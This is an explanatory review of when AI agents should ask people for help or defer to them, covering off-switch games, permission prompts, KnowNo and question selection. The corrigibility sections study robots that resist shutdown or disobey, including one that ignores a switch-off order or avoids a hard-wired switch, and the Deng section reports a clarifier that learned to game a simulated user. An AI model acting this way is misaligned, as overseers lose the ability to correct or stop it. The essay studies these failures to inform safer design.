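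The chance that a helper is in affects the robot's route as well as its question. Suppose an answer would save the robot 6 minutes. One helper is a 2-minute detour away but in the office only 30% of the time, so the trip has a net value of 0.3 × 6 − 2 = −0.2 minutes. Another is a 4-minute detour away and in 80% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 6 − 4 = 0.8 minutes. The robot should go to the more distant office. A planner that assumed both people were always in would choose the nearer office and find the helper out 70% of the time.

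### Too many possible conversations

An exact planner has to prepare for every series of actions and observations that might occur. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, give the number of such histories after d steps as (|A| × |O|)ᵈ, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. Flo had 20 actions and 16 kinds of observation, so three steps produce almost 33 million histories. Researchers call this growth the curse of history. Planners also face a curse of dimensionality, because each detail added to the model multiplies the number of states. Roy and colleagues could not solve Flo's full model exactly. Even a cut-down version with 7 states took 729 seconds to solve exactly, compared with 0.7 seconds for their approximation.

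Their approximation reduced each belief to its most probable state and its entropy, so the planner had a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty, but no information about what the alternatives were. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues group states that the system doesn't yet need to tell apart, and choose actions in a smaller summary of the problem. For their travel agent, Williams and Young computed good actions for a sample of 500 beliefs and extended them to the rest.

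Those planners do most of their computation before the conversation starts. Others plan during the conversation, and only from the current belief. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) describes a popular one, POMCP. It picks a possible state at random according to the belief, simulates a series of actions and observations from there, and records the total reward. It repeats this many times, running more simulations for actions that have done well so far and some for actions it has rarely tried. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

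POMCP can miss the value of a question whose answer becomes useful only much later, because few of its simulations include both the question and a good use of the answer. Pokharel adds a bonus based on entropy, and the new version did significantly better on a navigation test. Such a bonus would help the agent arranging the meeting, since each answer removes one of two bits of uncertainty. It could also lead the agent with the slides to ask about the rehearsal. Laouar and colleagues use the value of information itself to free up computing time. Their planner ignores observations where they would improve the plan by less than a set percentage, and uses the time to look further ahead. It beat the planners they compared it with on several standard problems.

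Some planning shortcuts leave a robot with no reason to ask questions. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, use a puzzle in which one door hides a reward of 100 and the other a tiger. Listening reveals where the tiger is but carries a penalty of 1. Opening a door at random has an expected value of 50, and listening first has a value of 99. A planner that assumes its uncertainty can never change values listening at 49, so it opens a door at random. Other planners assume that their uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is. Arora and colleagues write that these never listen either. Under their published formula, however, such a planner would listen in this puzzle, but it would rate doing nothing just as highly if that carried the same penalty.

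### Asking for help partway through a task

An agent can also hand its task to a stronger system, which is a form of escalation. In August 2026, Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, modelled a small language model that can pass a task to a larger one while it is still writing its answer. Let b be the small model's belief, at step t of T, that its finished answer will be right. Let q be the probability that the larger model gets the task right, g the cost of handing over, k the cost of each further step by the small model, and L the loss from a wrong final answer. Finishing alone has an expected cost of (T − t)k + (1 − b)L, and handing over costs g + (1 − q)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

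b < q − g/L + (T − t)k/L

With a perfect helper and no work left, the right-hand side is 1 − g/L, the threshold from the slides example with g as the cost of asking. A less reliable helper lowers this threshold. It also falls as the answer nears completion, because handing over then saves the small model less work.

This rule compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option of handing over later. In Shaikh's simulation, L is 1, q is 0.9, g is 0.15, k is 0.002 and an answer has 40 steps, so the threshold starts at 0.83 and ends at 0.75. The small model is right 60% of the time, so the belief that it is right starts well below the threshold, and the rule hands over 62% of tasks after the first step. But another step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and gives more evidence about how the answer is going.

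Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The policy's threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumps to 0.75. It hands over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the simpler rule, and gets 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, at a lower cost. Shortsightedness makes the small model ask too soon here, whereas it kept the agent arranging the meeting from asking at all. A constant threshold tuned by trial did almost as well as the best policy, with 95.8% right at the same cost.

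Calibration mattered more. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold in the formula, the expected extra loss from a wrong belief is at most L times the average error in that belief. In another simulation, 30% of the tasks the small model would fail produced the same signals as tasks it would complete successfully. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks the small model handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

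Shaikh also tried a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks with two real models, a small one that solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and a larger one that solved 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the small model alone. That comparison favors the pair because it counts all tokens equally, although the larger model uses more computation per token. A fairer comparison is with a system that always finished the small model's answer before deciding whether to hand over the task. That system needed over 40% more tokens for about the same accuracy.

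The formula also assumes that help is worth as much late as early. A user's answer may be worth less late in a task, since the agent may already have built a lot on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026) by removing a piece of information from 84 task descriptions and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. On a set of tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, agents that learned the goal at the 10% mark succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time. This fell to 50% at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark, against 40% with no clarification. Information about where to find the data lost its value more slowly. According to the abstract, any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none, but the results on code repair mostly contradict this. A goal supplied at the 90% mark still gave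 a success rate of 71%, against 46% without it. Most of these groups are small, with 12 to 31 combinations of task and model on code repair. In 300 separate sessions on office tasks, where agents could decide for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

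## The off-switch game and the value of asking a person who can be wrong

In the ticket-booking examples, callers knew where they wanted to go, and the errors came from the speech recogniser. When an agent asks for permission, the person can also make a mistake, by approving something harmful or stopping something useful. Much of the theory on this uses assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents the shared goal by a number θ, which the person knows and the robot (meaning any AI agent) has to infer. Finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP with θ as part of the hidden state, so the value of a question is calculated as it was for the ticket system. Asking and teaching both increase the shared reward, so the robot doesn't need to be programmed to ask and the person doesn't need to be told to teach.

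In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, but a robot that started out treating every θ as equally likely would infer a clear preference from this and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, a robot that understands this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50.

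Most early work on assistance games was limited to small problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes grid worlds with around ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons. REVOIR, a recent method for language-model agents, also builds on assistance games.

### Act, stop or let the person decide

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would do better to leave the switch alone. The robot is considering an action with utility U for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

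Without the person, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by stopping, so its best choice yields max(E[U], 0). A person who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and the gain from deferring is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of information for a choice between two acts, and it equals the EVPI because the agent learns from a correct verdict which act is better. It is never negative, by the same argument as Good's theorem, and it is positive whenever the action could be either good or bad.

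Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Deferring yields 8, because the person stops the action when it would be harmful, so the gain from deferring is 6. If the probability of a good outcome rises to 0.99, the gain drops to 0.3, and a robot that is certain of the outcome gains nothing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns the person's utility from their choices. The robot has a reason to leave the off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about that utility.

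A designer might therefore want to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot defers more but achieves less for the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, which is another argument for calibration.

The game also puts no penalty on taking up the person's attention. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that when asking carries a penalty, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. They don't think this is necessarily bad, since a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless. They also find that when the game has many rounds, the robot can have a reason to ignore an order to switch off. Suppose the robot proposes an action worth −1 when another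 is worth +1, and the person tells it to switch off. With 99 rounds left, the robot does better to stay on and propose the other action. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", removes this reason.

### How mistakes reduce the gain

Let s be the share of harmful actions that the person stops, and f the share of good actions that the person stops by mistake. In the example, deferring then yields 8(1 − f) − 6(1 − s), and the gain over acting at once is

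Δ = 6s − 8f

Someone who stops half the harmful actions and a quarter of the good ones still provides a gain of 1, but stopping actions at random, so that s and f are equal, makes things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

They model milder error with a "noisily rational" person, who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A higher β means more mistakes. With β at 10, this person allows the good action 73% of the time and the harmful one 5% of the time, for a gain of about 3.6. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

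Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its utility U, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what overruling gains because the person responds to U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what overruling would lose if it happened at random.

In this model, the person makes mistakes most often when little is at stake, and allows a harmful action at most half the time. People who approve commands for a coding agent can allow harmful ones much more often.

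### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default on several plans with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

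If we apply that rate to the example and assume the person approves every good action, the person also lets through 86.4% of the harmful ones. Deferring then yields 8 − 5.18 = 2.82, and the gain from asking falls from 6 to about 0.8. Asking is no longer worthwhile if its drawbacks outweigh that smaller gain. The answer still has some value, unlike the 80% accurate answer about the slides, because the person refuses only harmful actions.

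| Who checks the action | Harmful actions stopped | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A person who is always right | 100% | 6.0 |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | 1.0 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.3 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 5.3 |

The table assumes that nobody stops a good action. At the testers' overall rate, wrongly stopping about one good action in ten would cancel the gain. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the trial, so auto mode's 5.3 is an upper limit. The testers still added little to it, refusing only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

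In real programming, far fewer than one command in five is harmful. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and the user takes 5 seconds to read a prompt. With a perfect user, the prompts save time overall if a harmful command would lose more than 83 minutes of work. If the user catches 13.6% of harmful commands, the loss has to exceed about 10 hours. A loss that large is plausible for a deleted database, but not for most commands.

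The trial probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had no project of their own at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. Even if the rate were three times the measured 13.6%, most of the possible gain would remain unrealised.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users in general approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most commands are presumably safe and a careful user would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read plans. One question about a plan may therefore be worth more than dozens about single commands.

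*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. If prompts cause the decline that the trial found over a session, each question makes later answers worse, an effect that c usually leaves out. An agent would then do better to save its questions for the few actions where a mistake would be serious.

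Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers train agents on careless approvals. In the example, when a person who stops 13.6% of harmful actions approves an action, the probability that it is good should rise only from 0.80 to 0.82. An agent that assumes the person is never wrong will instead raise it to 1, and will have no reason to ask about such an action again.

### Obedience and wrong models of the person

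A robot might do better to overrule people who often make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders and may disobey them. It proves that always obeying is best only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

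The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that lacked features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an AI travel agent that scores trips only by price and duration might disobey a user who asks for a slow, expensive train because they are afraid of flying. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, checks how often they fit its model, and keeps obeying if they often don't.

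Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in a robot's reward function can remove its reason to listen to a person. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both above 1, so the robot calculates that no order could change the best action and that listening has zero value. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the others.

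Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-wire obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can, and the average turns negative again. The test that Milli and colleagues propose would miss some errors of this kind, because a robot that cannot tell two actions apart may believe it predicts the person perfectly while it always picks the worse one.

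Carey wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Gleave, in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accepts that wrong models are a real problem. But he replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. I find nothing in the off-switch calculation that would protect against Carey's case, because the error is in the numbers the robot puts into it.

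### When the agent knows something the person does not

So far we have assumed that the person knows U. But a coding agent may have read thousands of lines of code that its user has never seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

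| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, with the user giving the same answers as before. So even with a perfectly rational user and no penalty for asking, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking. If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2.

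Garber and colleagues prove that when one side knows everything the other does, that side can make the decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the user better information can, surprisingly, make the best assistant ask less often. This happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system when the user sees the full version number instead of only its first digit, though the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

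*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item at high speed, and its sensors show that this will make the shelf collapse. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grab is worth 430 to the operator and a hazardous one −840, so the operator would expect the plan to be worth 49 on average and approve it. The robot predicts this, so it proceeds without asking to avoid the penalty of 100, and the shelf collapses. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator treats a question as a warning and stops the robot.

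A robot that asked before every grab would lose this signal, and so would a coding agent that asked about every command. Either one would have to state the danger in the question, and the person would have to read it.

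## KnowNo and Collaborative Battleship: asking by uncertainty alone

The rules for LookOut, the ticket system and the off switch all need a number for how much harm a mistake would do. Designers often don't have that number, and some methods don't need it. KnowNo, a planner for robots, asks a person for help when more than one action looks plausible. In Collaborative Battleship, a game for testing how well people and language models ask questions, a program chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty most.

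### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot that someone has told to put the bowl in the microwave, when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then asks the model which letter is correct, and takes the probability of each letter as that action's score. (Scoring whole sentences worked worse, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.)

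The scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to find a cut-off. With an allowed error rate α of 15%, it works as follows:

1. The designer collects 400 example scenarios and marks the right action in each.
2. For each example, the program subtracts the right action's score from 1. A high result means that the model thought the right action improbable.
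3. The program sorts the 400 results from lowest to highest and takes number ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. Suppose this result is 0.77.
4. In a new scenario, the program keeps every action with a score of at least 1 − 0.77 = 0.23.
5. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from those that remain.

If the scores are 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one, both actions remain options, so the robot asks. If they are 0.80 and 0.15, it chooses the plastic bowl without asking.

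The cut-off works because a new scenario from the same source as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks 341st or lower is 341/401, just over 85%, and in those cases the right action survives. In general,

P(right action is kept) ≥ 1 − α

For a task with several steps, the program ranks each example by the lowest score among its correct actions. One cut-off then covers the whole task. *CoFineLLM* (2025) calibrates the same way, but also fine-tunes the language model to suit conformal prediction.

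### What the guarantee covers

The proof assumes that the examples and the new scenario are exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. In practice, the robot must encounter the same mix of requests and objects that the designer sampled. If it moves from an office kitchen to a nursing home, the 85% guarantee doesn't hold until someone collects new examples.

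The guarantee does not require good scores from the model, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues mostly used Google's PaLM 2, but they also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. With GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, while the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 examples that the designer might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives less. Ren and colleagues want to be 99% sure that their own set gives at least 85%, so with 400 examples they calibrate for an error rate of about 11%.

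It is also an average over all requests, including those where the robot asked. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks, and 13% of its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from the 33% of tasks it did alone, it got about two in five of those wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as limiting the risk of failure without verifying individual actions. The robot can check which bowl the user meant only by asking.

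Finally, Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the right action if it is on the list and stops the robot if it isn't. The permission prompts in Claude Code show that this assumption can be far from true.

### Results with real robots

One robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, but it had information about only some of them. Another robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method, Simple Set, which keeps the highest-scoring actions until their scores add up to a chosen total. They tuned that total so that both methods should produce the same number of correct plans.

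| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans with fewer requests for help than Simple Set. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot's movements failed about one time in seven and the guarantee covers only the plan. The help rates are high for a method meant to save people effort, though many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. *Introspective Planning* (2024) later found that KnowNo also asked too often about clear requests, and proposed a planner that asked less at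 the same success rate.

KnowNo also sometimes doesn't ask when an instruction is ambiguous. When told to put the soda in the drawer, it kept only an action that used the top drawer, although there was also a middle one. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the language model, which happened to favor the drawer the person meant.

### A spilled drink and a fire

KnowNo counts every wrong action as one error. Suppose bringing the wrong drink loses the user 5 minutes, while putting a metal bowl in the microwave starts a fire that loses 10,000. A question takes 1 minute. If the less probable action has a score of 0.15, which is below the cut-off of 0.23, the robot proceeds in both cases. If the scores are accurate, this is right for the drink, because the expected loss is 0.75 minutes, less than the time a question takes. For the bowl, the expected loss is 1,500 minutes, so the robot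 should ask.

A designer could sort requests by risk and calibrate each group with its own examples and α. Setting α to c/L keeps the average loss from mistakes at or below the cost of one question. This gives an α of 20% for drinks and 0.01% for bowls in microwaves. Calibrating by group also avoids meeting an overall error rate of 15% while a few dangerous requests have a much higher one.

The 0.01% error rate would need at least 9,999 examples, however. With 400 examples, the lowest error rate the method can support is 1 in 401. For any lower target, no cut-off is safe enough, so the robot keeps every action and always asks. That is probably the right policy for bowls in microwaves anyway, because the question takes a minute and people don't heat food all day. Sorting the requests is harder, because a system that doesn't recognize the danger of a metal bowl will put the request in the wrong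 group.

Conformal risk control limits the average loss instead of the rate of errors. The designer rates each possible mistake from 0 to 1, and the program picks the least cautious setting for which

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here ℓᵢ is the loss in example i at that setting, n is the number of examples, and α is now the average loss the designer accepts. The extra 1 allows for a new case that goes as badly as possible, and it also limits how low an average loss the method can guarantee. If a fire counts as 1, the lowest average loss that 400 examples can guarantee is 10,000/401, or about 25 minutes per request.

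*CORA* (2026) applies this to agents that operate phone apps, where the user sets a limit such as 1% on harmful actions. It still scores every harmful action as 1, regardless of severity. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) rates severity from 0 to 3. Its system passes risky queries from a helpful model to a more cautious rule. The helpful model alone had an average severity of 0.68. With the average limited to 0.30, the system passed about 72% of queries to the cautious rule and kept 63% of the helpful model's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer.

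A robot that only has to keep its losses under a limit doesn't weigh those losses against the burden of asking. Once it is under the limit, it will proceed even if a one-minute question would save an expected hour. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) comes closer to weighing the two, since its method is meant to keep the burden of clarification as low as the limit on risk allows, but someone still has to choose that limit.

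### Asking or shooting in Battleship

KnowNo always asks which of several actions the user meant, whereas players of Collaborative Battleship have to make up their own questions. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) adapted the board game Battleship for two players on the same side. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes/no question of the Spotter, who can see the whole board. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible.

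In the human experiment, 42 people played 126 games in pairs and took turns as Captain. Each hit added 20 cents to their bonus, and each miss took away 10 cents. Captains asked 8.2 questions per game on average, and pairs that asked more tended to score better. Spotters answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Some disputes came from the wording of questions. One Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", heard "yes", fired a series of misses and accused the Spotter of lying. The Spotter later explained that A2 is before C6.

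To choose questions, the researchers' program keeps a weighted sample of the boards that could still be the real one. A language model proposes several questions, and each becomes a short computer program that gives the answer for any board. The program can then add up the weight p of the boards where the answer is yes. If the Spotter answers wrongly with probability ε, the information gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

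where H is the entropy of a yes/no outcome. The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the Captain will hear, and the second is the part that comes from the Spotter's mistakes. Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A question that splits the boards evenly then gains 0.53 bits, the most possible, and a question with a 10% chance of a true yes gains 0.21. After the answer, boards that contradict it lose weight but stay in the sample, in case the Spotter was wrong.

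To choose between asking and shooting, the program takes the question with the highest information gain and looks one step ahead. Let h be the chance of a hit with the best shot now, and h′ the average chance of a hit with the best shot after the answer. The Captain asks if

0.95 × h′ > h

Suppose h is 0.40, and the answer is equally likely to raise the best chance of a hit to 0.70 or lower it to 0.30. Then h′ is 0.50, which the 5% discount reduces to 0.475. The Captain asks because 0.475 is more than 0.40. This is a value-of-information calculation in which a hit is worth 1, a miss is worth 0, and the discount acts as a penalty for asking.

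However, the program ignores the value of information when choosing a question, so it can miss a useful one. Suppose the best shot is D4, with a 0.40 chance of a hit, and the next best square has a 0.35 chance whatever the Spotter says about D4. A question about a far corner might split the boards evenly without changing the chances of either square. The program picks this question because it gains 0.53 bits, finds that it wouldn't improve the next shot, and shoots instead. "Is there a ship on D4?" gains only 0.51 bits but raises the average chance of a hit to 0.56. The program would have asked this question if it had considered it.

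### People, unaided models and aided models

Grand and colleagues added these methods one at a time to language models playing as Captain. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. A perfect score is 1.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
| Program that never asks and shoots at the most probable square | 0.614 | 0 | – |
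| Llama 4 Scout, unaided | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| with calculated questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.47 |
| with calculated shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.27 |
| with both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.48 |
| with both and the ask-or-shoot rule | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, unaided | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.47 |

Asking questions improved people's play only enough to match a program that never asks but estimates where the ships are from the results of its shots. For Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, far better questions raised the score by only 0.026, because the model did not use the answers to choose better shots. Calculating the shots raised it by 0.318. When the shots were calculated, better questions added 0.056, about twice as much. An answer has value only if the agent acts on it well, which is also a condition of Good's theorem.

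The fully aided Llama won 82% of matched comparisons with people and 67% of those with GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-4o improved similarly, from 0.450 to 0.782. GPT-5 gained little from calculated questions or shots, and the researchers did not test it with the ask-or-shoot rule because of the expense. That rule mainly changed when the models asked questions. The weaker models asked most of theirs at the start of the game when unaided, and the rule spread them out.

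Judged by score alone, people who left seven questions unused seem to have played badly, because questions used up no shots and did not reduce the bonus. The score does not count the time and effort it takes to think of a question and wait for the answer.

### Even splits, and when they are also the most valuable questions

A programmer's request for code may also fit many programs. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, call a request ambiguous if it allows solutions that the user would not accept. In their method, a language model writes several candidate questions and a sample of solutions that fit the request. The method works out the answer each solution implies for each question, then asks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly. The user's reply becomes a new requirement, and the process can repeat.

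They prove that if all solutions are equally probable, then among questions with the same number of possible answers, one that splits the solutions evenly has the highest information gain. They assume equal probabilities because the solutions a model rates most probable may not be the ones the user wants. In an animal-guessing game, using the model's own probabilities did significantly worse than treating all sampled animals as equally probable. The even-split method also beat asking the model directly for a good question, though by less with a stronger model.

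In a second experiment, on 48 programming problems, the questions were test cases. The user either confirmed that a given result was right or supplied the correct output for a given input. Up to four well-chosen questions improved the code more than four that the model simply thought up. Supplying an output was more informative than confirming one, but it would also be more work for a real user. (In the experiment, a reference program gave the answers.)

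Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain, but in their experiments the cost is the same for every question, so it never affects which question is chosen. They leave open when to stop asking. A designer who wanted to use the cost to decide when to stop would have to specify how many minutes of the user's time one bit of information is worth, which depends on the stakes.

The best question can be one that splits the possibilities evenly. Suppose an instruction has eight equally probable readings, each calls for a different action, and all mistakes are equally bad. The agent can ask "Is it the first reading?" or "Is it one of the first four?" Either question raises its chance of acting correctly from 1/8 to 2/8, so one-step lookahead gives them the same value. But three questions that each halve the possibilities make the agent certain, while three guesses at single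 readings raise its chance only to 4/8. Halving has the higher information gain from the start, at 1 bit against 0.54, and it also has the higher value when the calculation looks three questions ahead.

Guessing games meet these conditions. Grand and colleagues also tested a version of *Guess Who?* with 100 characters, eight questions and a single guess at the end. Choosing the questions and guesses by calculation raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 30% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. Information gain and value also agree if one question would remove all uncertainty, because no other question can then score higher on either measure.

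They can disagree when several readings call for the same action, as with the client meeting and its rehearsal, or when one mistake is much worse than the others. The problem remains even if all the readings are assumed to be equally likely. Asking about the rehearsal then has the same information gain as asking about the staff meeting, 0.92 bits, although only the question about the staff meeting could change which slides the agent updates.

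### Information gain as a training reward

The methods above calculate each question's information gain while the agent is at work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use information gain to train a small language model, the clarifier, to ask good questions. The clarifier works alongside an AI customer service agent. Each time the agent has used a tool, such as an order database, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent.

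During training, the researchers know the user's full request G. They reward a question Q with answer A, after a conversation x, by

R = (1/n) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where P is the clarifier's own probability for the text of G, and n is the number of tokens in it. Silence earns 0. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking for confirmation that they still want the gray leather pair earns −0.05. Asking how they want to pay brings out the number of a gift card and earns 0.65, which means that each token of the request becomes about 1.9 times as probable on average.

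During training, another language model plays the user. At first, whenever the clarifier asked whether there was anything else, the simulated user revealed more of the request, so the clarifier learned to ask only that. Deng and colleagues then told the simulated user to answer vague questions with replies like "No, that's all."

They trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with the more cooperative simulated user. The table gives results for one agent, Qwen3-8B.

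| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user gives the full request at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. The clearest result is that it asked far fewer questions than an untrained clarifier and did no worse. The gains in success are small, and a single airline task accounts for 2 percentage points. Qwen3-8B left more than four in five tasks unfinished even when it received the full request at the start, so most of its failures had some cause other than missing information. Success peaked at intermediate limits on the number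 of questions, then leveled off or fell at higher limits.

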